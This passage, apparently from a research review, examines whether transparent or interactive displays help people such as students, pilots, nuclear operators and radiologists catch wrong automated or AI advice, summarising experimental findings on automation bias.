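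The software's mistakes came from overlooking a condition or misjudging its effect. The map on the same screen showed the real conditions, so a student with the detailed view could compare it with the map and find the mistake. Every student completed 50 missions with the basic view, 50 with the detailed view and 50 in which they could choose the view.

In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, letting students choose their view did not help them reject wrong advice or tell right advice from wrong any better than either fixed view did. They asked for the detailed view on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, although it added no waiting time and didn't clutter the screen. About a fifth never asked for it.

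In the first experiment, those who asked for the detailed view did so more often for missions they had rated as difficult. But they asked for it about equally often for missions marked low risk and high risk, even though mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus.

Choosing whether to see the detailed view had little chance to help in these experiments, because the view did not make students significantly better at telling right advice from wrong even when it was compulsory. In the first experiment, it mainly made them more inclined to accept the software's advice. Choosing might still help if the extra detail were more useful, or if the people choosing were trained operators who knew what to look for.

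In the second experiment, students reported more trust in the software when they could choose than when they had only the basic view. The extra trust isn't clearly false confidence, since they also accepted slightly more of the software's correct advice, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no matching gain in catching its errors.

### A little control over the answer

Pessimists worry that people accept an AI's output more readily when they feel in control of it. The best evidence for this comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), which studied the opposite problem. People often refuse to use a forecasting model after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do.

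The researchers asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. People could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% of those who could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

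The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% for up to five and 68% for up to two. An adjustment of two percentiles can do very little about an average error of 17.5, and people with that limit changed forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

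In the first study, another group saw each of the model's forecasts and could change it as much as they liked, but they still stayed close to it. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues think the model's figure served as an anchor. In a third study, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were.

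In these experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses, because they were more willing to use it and its forecasts were better than most people's own. That willingness would presumably do harm if the model were worse than the person using it, but the researchers didn't test such a model. They also measured how far off people's forecasts were, not how often people rejected a wrong forecast from the model.

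Moving a forecast by two percentiles also differs from the control most displays offer, because it changes the answer itself and the person then shares responsibility for it. Most displays let reviewers change only what they see, for example by filtering a chart or replaying an agent's steps. That kind of control did not significantly increase reliance on the AI in either Abbaspour Onari and colleagues' mushroom experiment or Liu and colleagues' tasks. The risk of relying too much on the AI may be greater in tools that let reviewers edit the output before approving it, because a small correction could make the rest of a bad draft feel like their own work.

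## Whether better displays help pilots and control-room operators notice failures

In the early 1990s, airline pilots tried software that proposed a plan for them to approve or change. When a storm blocks the planned route, the crew has to find another that avoids the weather without using too much fuel. A computer can let the pilots sketch a route on a map and show them how much fuel and time it would take, or it can suggest a route of its own.

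Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared these kinds of help in an experiment with 30 pilots. They expected such software to fail occasionally, because any computer model of such a complicated task leaves things out. They therefore tested what pilots did when the automatic suggestion was poor.

In a comparison like this, pilots who only sketch also receive no suggestion, so they have to think about the weather themselves before choosing a route. If they avoid a poor route, the reason may be the lack of a suggestion rather than the sketching, as with the missing verdict in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. But these pilots also miss good suggestions.

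An automatic message can distort what people remember seeing. In a 1998 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulator received a false message that an engine was on fire. Some of them later recalled other signs of fire, although the simulator had shown none. Those pilots might have sincerely said that they had checked before acting. Someone evaluating a display could get similarly false answers by asking reviewers whether they looked at the evidence, so it would be safer to record what they looked at or opened.

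### Attentional tunnelling

Attentional tunnelling means concentrating on one display or task for so long that something important elsewhere goes unnoticed. Aviation researchers worry about it most with the "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned flight path as a tunnel of boxes over a three-dimensional picture of the terrain. The pilot steers through the boxes.

The tunnel makes flying much easier. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, had 40 pilots fly landing approaches in a simulator. Half used the tunnel, while the other half saw the same terrain but got the same guidance through written heading and altitude commands. Pilots with the tunnel strayed 14.8 metres from the path on average, compared with 202.6 metres for the others.

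*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), written for NASA, combined earlier simulator studies to find out how such displays affect whether pilots notice surprises. Each study had confronted pilots with something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light in the cockpit. The researchers found 34 suitable studies and pooled the results of 25. They also looked at head-up displays, Litt's preferred model for AI tools.

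| Display | Type of event | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | Complete surprise outside the window | 55% | 33% |
| Head-up display | Any unexpected event outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display | Unexpected event in the cockpit | 46% | 51% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, a conference paper on the same project by Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), covers 35 studies and reports miss rates of 55% with the tunnel and 26% without it. The size of the gap therefore depends on which studies are included, but in both versions pilots with the tunnel missed more than half of the unexpected events outside.

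The evidence on head-up displays is less clear. Pilots using one missed fewer complete surprises than pilots without one (37% against 48%), but the difference was not significant. Wickens and colleagues suspect that pilots with the display missed fewer because some of the studies without it used a tunnel instead. Such problems are hard to avoid when comparing studies with different pilots, aircraft and events. All the studies took place in simulators, since nobody can safely stage an engine failure or a blocked runway on a real flight.

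The researchers also tested a model of why pilots miss things. It treats the eye as moving between the instruments and the window according to how strongly each area attracts attention:

attraction = w₁ × salience − w₂ × effort + w₃ × expectancy + w₄ × value

Salience is how much the area stands out, and effort is how far the eye has to travel to reach it. Expectancy is how often something changes there, and value is how much the information matters for the task. The w's are weights. The simulated eye moves twice a second, and if it doesn't land on an unexpected event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts the event as missed.

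A tunnel display changes constantly and contains almost everything the pilot needs for steering, so it scores high on both expectancy and value. When Wickens and colleagues raised those two settings for the main flight instrument, the model's predicted miss rate for events outside rose about as much as pilots' miss rate had in the real studies. Predicted and actual miss rates correlated at 0.73 across conditions. This is only moderate support for the model, because there were just six conditions and the researchers had picked ones with strong effects.

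If the model is roughly right, a person can tunnel without overtrusting the display or reasoning badly, just by looking where they have found the most useful information so far. Trust questionnaires would not detect this, and neither would a test that included only errors visible on the display. The automated cue in Yeh and Wickens's terrain search similarly drew attention away from unexpected targets.

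### When the tunnel helped

Iani and Wickens's own experiment went against the worry about tunnelling. On the last approach, a storm on the navigation map changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between a short path and a detour. The change was too slow to see as it happened. Asked afterwards, 60% of the pilots with the tunnel said they had noticed it, compared with 20% of those without. Half the pilots also heard an air traffic call about a thunderstorm, and the researchers didn't count anyone who noticed the weather only after the call. Among pilots who got no call, 40% of those with the tunnel said they had noticed the change, and none of those without it did.

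Iani and Wickens think the tunnel made flying so easy that pilots had attention to spare. They give two reasons why the usual harm didn't appear. First, watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, though they had no particular reason to expect a change, whereas the events missed in earlier studies were complete surprises. Second, the storm was visible on a map in the corner of the cockpit display, while the missed events were visible only through the window.

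The findings on noticing rely on what pilots reported after the flight, and Mosier and colleagues' experiment shows how unreliable such reports can be. Pilots with the tunnel were not significantly more likely to choose the detour (45% did, compared with 35% of the others). But the short path wasn't always a mistake, because for half of the pilots the storm was moderate and would not have crossed it.

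Together, the two sets of results suggest that an easy-to-use display frees attention for problems the person is already watching for, at least if they appear nearby. It does less for unexpected problems that the display doesn't contain, and may make people more likely to miss them. A very good diagram of an AI's reasoning could plausibly help a reviewer spot a faulty step but make them more likely to miss a relevant document that the AI never opened, although these experiments tested pilots and not reviewers of AI output.

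Pilots also notice more when they expect trouble. In the NASA synthesis, they missed 50% of outside events when the event was the first thing to go wrong, but 23% after something else had failed. Tunnel displays may explain part of this gap, because they were more common in the studies of first failures.

### Naive realism and the replay tool

Designers often choose between displays by asking users which one they like. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reports a series of studies for the US Navy in which users repeatedly preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. The title refers to this misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays.

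In one example, users liked maps that showed ships and aircraft as small three-dimensional models, and thought the models would be easy to recognise. In tests of naming, memory and visual search, they identified the craft better from flat, abstract military symbols. Real aircraft look much alike, so realistic models of them do too, whereas designers can make symbols look clearly different. Perspective also makes it hard to tell an aircraft's heading from its descent, so one flying level towards the south-east may appear to point the same way as one descending towards the east.

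People misjudge distances in such scenes as well. Depth shrinks faster than width as things get further away, but people tend to assume both shrink at the same rate, so they underestimate how far apart distant objects are. They rarely notice, because their sense of distance is accurate within arm's reach, where touch constantly corrects it. People may still prefer realistic displays because the displays feel accurate and ordinary use doesn't reveal the error.

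Smallman and St. John's work on interruptions bears more directly on interactive displays. Someone monitoring a busy military map may look away for a minute and then need to know what has changed. People often missed changes that happened while they were away, and in some tests they did little better than chance at spotting changes that happened while they were watching. They also overestimated how well they could notice changes.

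The researchers compared two remedies. One was an instant-replay tool, which let people play back at high speed the period they had missed. Many participants and fellow specialists predicted it would be useful. The other was a table, always on the screen, in which software listed the important changes. With the table, people responded up to 80% faster and missed no changes. People using replay did worse than those with no tool, because they kept missing new changes while they watched old ones.

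This is one of the few results in which people did worse with a display they could control than without it, but it doesn't count against every kind of replay. While people replay earlier events on a live map, they aren't watching current ones. A programmer who replays an AI agent's finished work doesn't have this problem, because nothing new happens in the meantime. Replay might still waste the programmer's time, because it shows everything in its original order and leaves the programmer to notice what matters.

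Replay and the table also differed in more than form, because the software behind the table detected changes for its users, much as ReasonDiag's red marks pointed people towards suspect steps. The software recorded the important changes reliably, so nobody missed one, but a table that left some out could well produce tunnelling of its own. Smallman and St. John also designed the table themselves, and their article summarises the replay experiment without giving its size or miss rates, so I would trust the direction of the result more than its strength.

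### Showing how the software reached its advice

The strongest evidence in favour of better displays comes from work on automation transparency, which means showing operators the reasons, limits or expected results behind automated advice. A widely used model distinguishes three levels of transparency: what the automation is trying to do, its reasons, and what it expects to happen if the operator follows the advice, including how uncertain that is. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed.

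Much of this research uses the same uncrewed-vehicle task as Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, but participants see a set amount of detail instead of choosing how much to see.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people, mostly students, on 120 missions each. Everyone saw bars showing the software's final scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility to others. Half also saw which conditions the software had taken into account, such as a thunderstorm, and how much it had added to or subtracted from the scores for each.

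This display is close to ideal by the standards of both the optimists and those who insist on independent evidence. It showed the software's workings next to the map of the true conditions, and people could compare the two in seconds. People with the fuller display both accepted correct advice and correctly judged whether the software's information was accurate on 94% of the relevant missions, compared with 88% for the others. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds compared with 18.0, and found the work less demanding.

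The fuller display was especially useful with unreliable software. The software was fully right on 90% of missions for some people and on only 65% for others. With the simpler display, people with the less reliable software handled its correct advice worse than people with the reliable version, presumably because they had become suspicious of all its advice. With the fuller display, the two groups did about equally well. Seeing that a particular piece of advice was sound seems to have kept people from rejecting it just because the software was unreliable.

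### Whether people reject more of the wrong advice

Accepting more good advice is a benefit, but it is not the same as catching errors. Two other experiments help show the difference.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students completed 100 vehicle missions with a simple display and 100 with a detailed one. The simple display showed only how much weight the software gave each factor, and the detailed one added the scores and the calculations behind them. The software's advice was right 75% of the time.

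Pharmer and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency. They had 56 students steer a ship away from collisions with the help of software that recommended turning left or right. The software was wrong on eight of 32 turns. Half of the students also saw the software's confidence as a percentage.

| Experiment | What the fuller display added | Catch rate without it | Catch rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
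| Gegoff and colleagues, 90% reliable software | How the software calculated each score | 67% | 65% |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | The scores and how the software calculated them | 72% | 73% |
| Pharmer and colleagues | The software's confidence | 49% | 39% |

None of these differences is significant. In all three experiments, people accepted a substantial share of the wrong advice, and showing them more information did not detectably change that share.

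In the two vehicle experiments, correct decisions became quicker, taking a quarter less time in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, but catch rates did not change. These results count against the optimists' expectation that quicker checking leads to more catches. Catch rates had room to rise, since people still missed about a third of the errors.

People may have used the time they saved to finish sooner instead of looking more carefully. Gegoff and colleagues think those with the fuller display paid less attention to its details when the software was usually right. That group caught 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable software and 65% from the more reliable version. But the researchers didn't track eye movements, and they acknowledge that some people may have looked at the workings without understanding them.

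The 2024 experiment measured students' sensitivity separately from their criterion, meaning how readily they accepted advice. With the detailed display, they accepted about 91% of correct advice instead of 86%, and their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.81 to 2.15, so they got better at telling right advice from wrong. But they also became readier to accept whatever the software recommended, which offset the gain on wrong advice, and they caught it about as often as before. In the standard signal detection model, the same gain in sensitivity with no change in the criterion would have raised the catch rate by about five percentage points.

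Judging by the averages, students chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with the simple display and 86.5% with the detailed one. That gain is worthwhile unless missed errors do far more harm than false alarms.

More transparency has not helped in every experiment. According to the introduction to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people given more transparency rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from correct advice. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier survey of five experiments in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

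Explanations can also raise trust without changing how often people reject wrong recommendations. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people who received an explanation of the automation rated their trust in it at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for those who didn't. Participants followed 71% of the wrong recommendations, and the explanation made no difference to this. It also made little difference to how often they agreed with the automation overall, so the extra trust looks a lot like false confidence.

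### Stated confidence and advance explanations

Pharmer and colleagues' result is weak evidence against confidence displays in general, because the percentages in their experiment were not very informative. On the hardest problems, the software displayed 65% to 69% confidence but was right only 59% of the time. On the easiest, it displayed 75% to 80% and was always right. A student who trusted these numbers would have had little reason to treat the two kinds of problem differently.

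In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the confidence figures matched how often the software was right. Half of the students saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they learned beforehand that this meant 90% or 60%. These students rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of the correct advice when it was less confident, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels. The labels seem to have made them more suspicious on some missions and less suspicious on others, without improving their judgement.

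Telling people beforehand how the software works may have helped more. In an earlier experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students were first told that the collision software took the rules of navigation into account, including the rule that a ship giving way should pass behind the other. They accepted 61% of correct advice to turn left, which went against that rule, compared with 48% in a previous study with an older version of the software. They also rejected 32% of the wrong advice, compared with 15% in the previous study.

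That is an improvement in both directions, which none of the confidence displays achieved. The finding is promising but needs a proper comparison, because the software had changed as well as the instructions, the two groups came from separate studies, and each student in the later study saw only four pieces of wrong advice.

### Less checking and the same accuracy

More transparent displays might make people check software's advice less, as well as decide faster. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) gave people a calculator for verifying software's advice on uncrewed vehicles, with a small penalty for using it. People with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

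Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, since people reached the same standard with less effort. That is fair if the display already gave people the information they would have got from the calculator. But people may have begun to treat the display as a substitute for checking, which would cause problems once the display itself contained a mistake. The reported results don't settle which reading is right. They do show that more transparency need not lead to more scrutiny, even when people have a direct way to check.

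Higher stakes had a clearer effect than transparency did. When a mistake cost more money, people used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice. Simply asking people to be careful seems less effective. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust in the software seemed inappropriate, they received a reminder to take their time and check the display. More transparency improved accuracy, but the reminders did not improve it further.

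### Information with and without a recommendation

In nearly all of this research, the extra information comes with a recommendation, which could be necessary for the information's benefits or could limit them. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the information from the recommendation. They gave 142 students no extra information, the software's scores, or the scores with workings. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without.

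The researchers expected information to help more when no recommendation came with it, because people would have to use it. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the software's information was accurate (94% against 93%), which is some sign that they looked more carefully. But they chose the right vehicle less often (85% of missions against 89%). The extra information significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation.

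Gegoff and colleagues conclude that information is useful only when it comes with a recommendation. I think this goes further than their data, because in a direct test the benefit of information did not differ significantly with and without a recommendation (p = .28). It is safer to conclude that recommendations helped and that the value of the information remains uncertain.

Even so, the result is quite different from Jain and colleagues', where people did best on difficult sentences when they saw evidence without a verdict. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this. The vehicle software recommended the right choice 82.5% of the time, while the fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of the difficult sentences, so its verdict was much less useful. The students could also see the true conditions on the map in every version of the display, so even the group with no extra information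 had independent evidence. The other groups mainly gained the software's account of that evidence.

One smaller finding suggests that better displays can help. Students who saw the scores with workings made correct decisions faster than those who saw the scores alone (15.7 seconds against 19.9), even though they had more on the screen. The workings let them check a score by comparing numbers instead of redoing the sum.

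### Nuclear control rooms

Nearly all the transparency experiments described so far tested students who had learned the task an hour earlier. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant.

In a plant like this, the crew see only the effects of much of the automation, such as an interlock that stops a valve from opening or a controller that adjusts a flow. In the first two of their three experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson displayed the activity of these small automatic devices on the crew's screens, and the crews performed better. This is some of the best evidence that transparency helps professionals in a realistic setting.

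The third experiment tested automation that took over whole procedures from the crew, with dedicated displays showing what it was doing. Transparency did not bring the same benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson advise against assuming that what works for valves and controllers will also work for more agent-like automation.

Neither kind of automation offers advice for the crew to accept or reject, so the experiments don't give a catch rate. They test how well crews keep track of what a machine is doing, which is closer to supervising an AI agent than to checking a single answer. The difference in results may arise because a stuck valve or an active interlock is a single fact, and an operator who sees it knows what it means for the plant, while an automated procedure is a sequence of decisions. Seeing which step the procedure has reached doesn't tell the crew whether that step was right. Li and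 colleagues suspected the same problem with LinkQ's progress diagram. Lack of expertise can't explain why the displays failed to help in the third experiment, since these crews were licensed to run the plant.

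## Whether expertise protects clinicians from wrong AI advice

Clinicians ought to be better at catching AI errors than most of the people in the experiments so far. A radiologist has spent years learning what tumours look like, and the scan on the screen provides evidence independent of the AI. In the simple model of checking (e × h × B > k), training raises h, the chance that a check will reveal the error. B, the benefit of avoiding the error, is also very large when the error is a missed cancer.

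But many scans are as ambiguous as the hardest biographies, and even good radiologists disagree about them. An AI that contradicts a radiologist may well be right, so it makes sense for radiologists to defer to it sometimes. Clinicians also defer to people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as AI advice. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Some of what looks like automation bias in medicine may therefore be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

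### Where image overlays come from

An image overlay is a layer of colour, outlines or boxes on top of a scan. One common kind, the heat map or saliency map, shows which parts of the image influenced the AI's score for a diagnosis. The simplest method works out how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

heat at pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Here S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. Software then colours the pixels with the highest values. These maps tend to be speckled, so a method called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Another method, Grad-CAM, works on a coarse grid inside the neural network and stretches the result over the scan, so the coloured patch may cover much more than the detail that mattered to the score.

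Boxes and outlines usually come from a detection model trained on scans with abnormalities marked. The model gives each suspicious region a location and a score, and the display shows only regions that score above a threshold. A region just below the threshold looks the same on the display as one with nothing suspicious in it.

Both kinds of overlay show where something is without identifying it. A red patch over a white area in the right lung could mark pneumonia or a tumour. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an AI for detecting aneurysms (dangerous bulges in arteries) that marked an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. The AI had marked a real feature of the artery, so a reader needed to know some anatomy to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane,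 in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a saliency map can make an incorrect assessment feel more convincing.

Radiologists had a similar problem in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and find local errors, but it didn't let them evaluate how the AI had classified the cancer. They most trusted a different type, which followed their own clinical reasoning.

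### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

The best-known experiment on clinical experience comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

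| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced ones, but still got over half of those cases wrong.

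The right-hand column gives a minimum catch rate, since a radiologist could reject the suggested category and then choose another wrong one. The comparison is between suggestions, not between working with and without AI, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 cases even without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they respond to a tool in use.

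The least experienced radiologists were especially swayed when the AI suggested a more serious category than the true one. Their average bias score in these cases was 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

Experience gave more complete protection in the aneurysm study, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, though, one unusually stubborn expert could have made a large difference.

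*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares early-stage and advanced radiology residents. Misleading risk estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases. Advanced residents, who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading estimates as with correct ones. This suggests that a few months of relevant practice may protect people more than general seniority does. However, the early-stage residents put only 44% of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS category even when the AI was right, so they also had trouble with the task itself.

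### Heat maps and boxes on chest X-rays

If expertise protects people only partly, an explanation might add some protection. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They had each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

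Each clinician then saw predictions from a standard model on three cases and from a deliberately biased model on three others. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' own university, reports that the heat maps showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density.

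Fok and Weld doubt that exposing an AI's bad reasoning often helps, and here it made little difference. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps could have done anything from slight harm to moderate good. Sarah Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. These clinicians were not radiologists, and many may not have realised that colour over the bones was a warning.

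Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 220 doctors, 132 of them in radiology. Most were still in training. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays in a working image viewer and then saw advice presented as an AI's, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some doctors also saw a "local" explanation, a box around the region the diagnosis was based on. Others saw a "global" one, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition to compare with the patient's. The doctors could return to the viewer at any time.

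The table gives accuracy in both experiments. The figures for Jabbour and colleagues come from adding the reported changes to the 73.0% baseline. Their standard model was sometimes wrong.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accuracy with right or standard advice | Accuracy with wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | None | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat map | 77.4% | 63.9% |
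| Johns Hopkins | Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Johns Hopkins | Typical X-ray | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped doctors significantly more than typical X-rays when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, doctors did badly with both, with no significant difference between the two. This counts against the view that independent evidence is what matters, because every doctor had looked at the original X-ray before seeing the advice. But some of the X-rays were hard to read, and the study had no group without advice, so we can't tell how often the doctors would have been right on their own.

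The results also varied widely between cases. When the AI mislabeled pneumonia as congestion in the lung's veins, 24 of 45 doctors still gave the right diagnosis. When it reported a lung nodule in a patient with a broken rib, only eight of 58 did. Even with the right advice, only 54% of doctors diagnosed the fracture.

Doctors who were shown boxes agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that they relied on the advice without checking it. Speed alone can't establish that, because boxes might also make checking faster, as the drawn routes did in the mazes. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the doctors found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so questionnaires would not have revealed its effect on accuracy.

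Other studies give little reason to expect heat maps to help much. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether they helped on the cases the AI got wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that defines explanations broadly, reports that five of 13 studies found that explanations improved clinicians' performance, six found no effect and two found harm.

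### Diagnoses from language models

Language models can generate written explanations for a diagnosis, which at least gives the clinician an argument to check, but these explanations are also fluent when they are wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

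Across all six cases, physicians who received the error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received the flawed set. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the averages were 84.9% and 73.3%. If the second group matched the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, its accuracy on the three with flawed ones was about 62%.

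That would be a large drop, but it would still leave these physicians well ahead of the doctors who saw wrong advice in the Johns Hopkins experiment. The tasks differed, though, and the physicians in Pakistan could choose whether to look at the advice. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. AI training didn't remove the problem, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced it.

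Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

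In the table, a catch means the radiologist's final diagnosis differed from the AI's wrong one. Results appear as ranges because they depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The figures for the list refer to its top diagnosis.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| List of five | 65% | 20–37% | 12–25% |
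| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 70% | 6–9% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without AI and 7.2 ahead of those who saw only a diagnosis. But they rejected wrong answers about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so this comparison doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them accept more of the right answers. The AI also gave more right answers when it wrote out its steps. When the researchers kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

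The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The cases where the AI put the wrong diagnosis first may also have been harder. The AI was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, so one or two difficult cases could change the catch rates considerably.

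The reasoning helped radiologists with more than 12 years' experience about as much as those with less. But the situation differs from an expert supervising a weaker system, because the AI alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A radiologist who accepted all of the AI's advice would have done better than the average participant.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), clinicians used a simulated decision aid that explained its advice in words, with a heat map or with both. The written explanations led to severe overreliance, but they could help when combined with heat maps. Explanations were most useful when correct advice came with a correct explanation and wrong advice with a visibly wrong one. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a wrong explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis. Experts may notice flawed reasoning more easily in some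 tasks than in others, but neither study tested why.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary practice, in which a chatbot prepared assessments before patients saw a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied these assessments, but could hardly tell apart the notes of doctors who had received them and those who hadn't. This suggests that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it is little evidence of whether they would catch errors, because the trial planted none and a doctor could adopt one wrong idea without the notes as a whole looking different.

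### Tools that clinicians can operate

None of these experiments tested whether controlling the explanation helps clinicians. Two studies of more interactive tools come closer, but neither measured how often clinicians rejected wrong output.

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) describes SMILY, which helps pathologists find past images similar to the one they are examining. A pathologist can crop the image to the part that matters, pick out good examples from the results, or move sliders to ask for more or less of a feature. For example, one slider adjusts how much gland fusion appears in the results, a feature that helps distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

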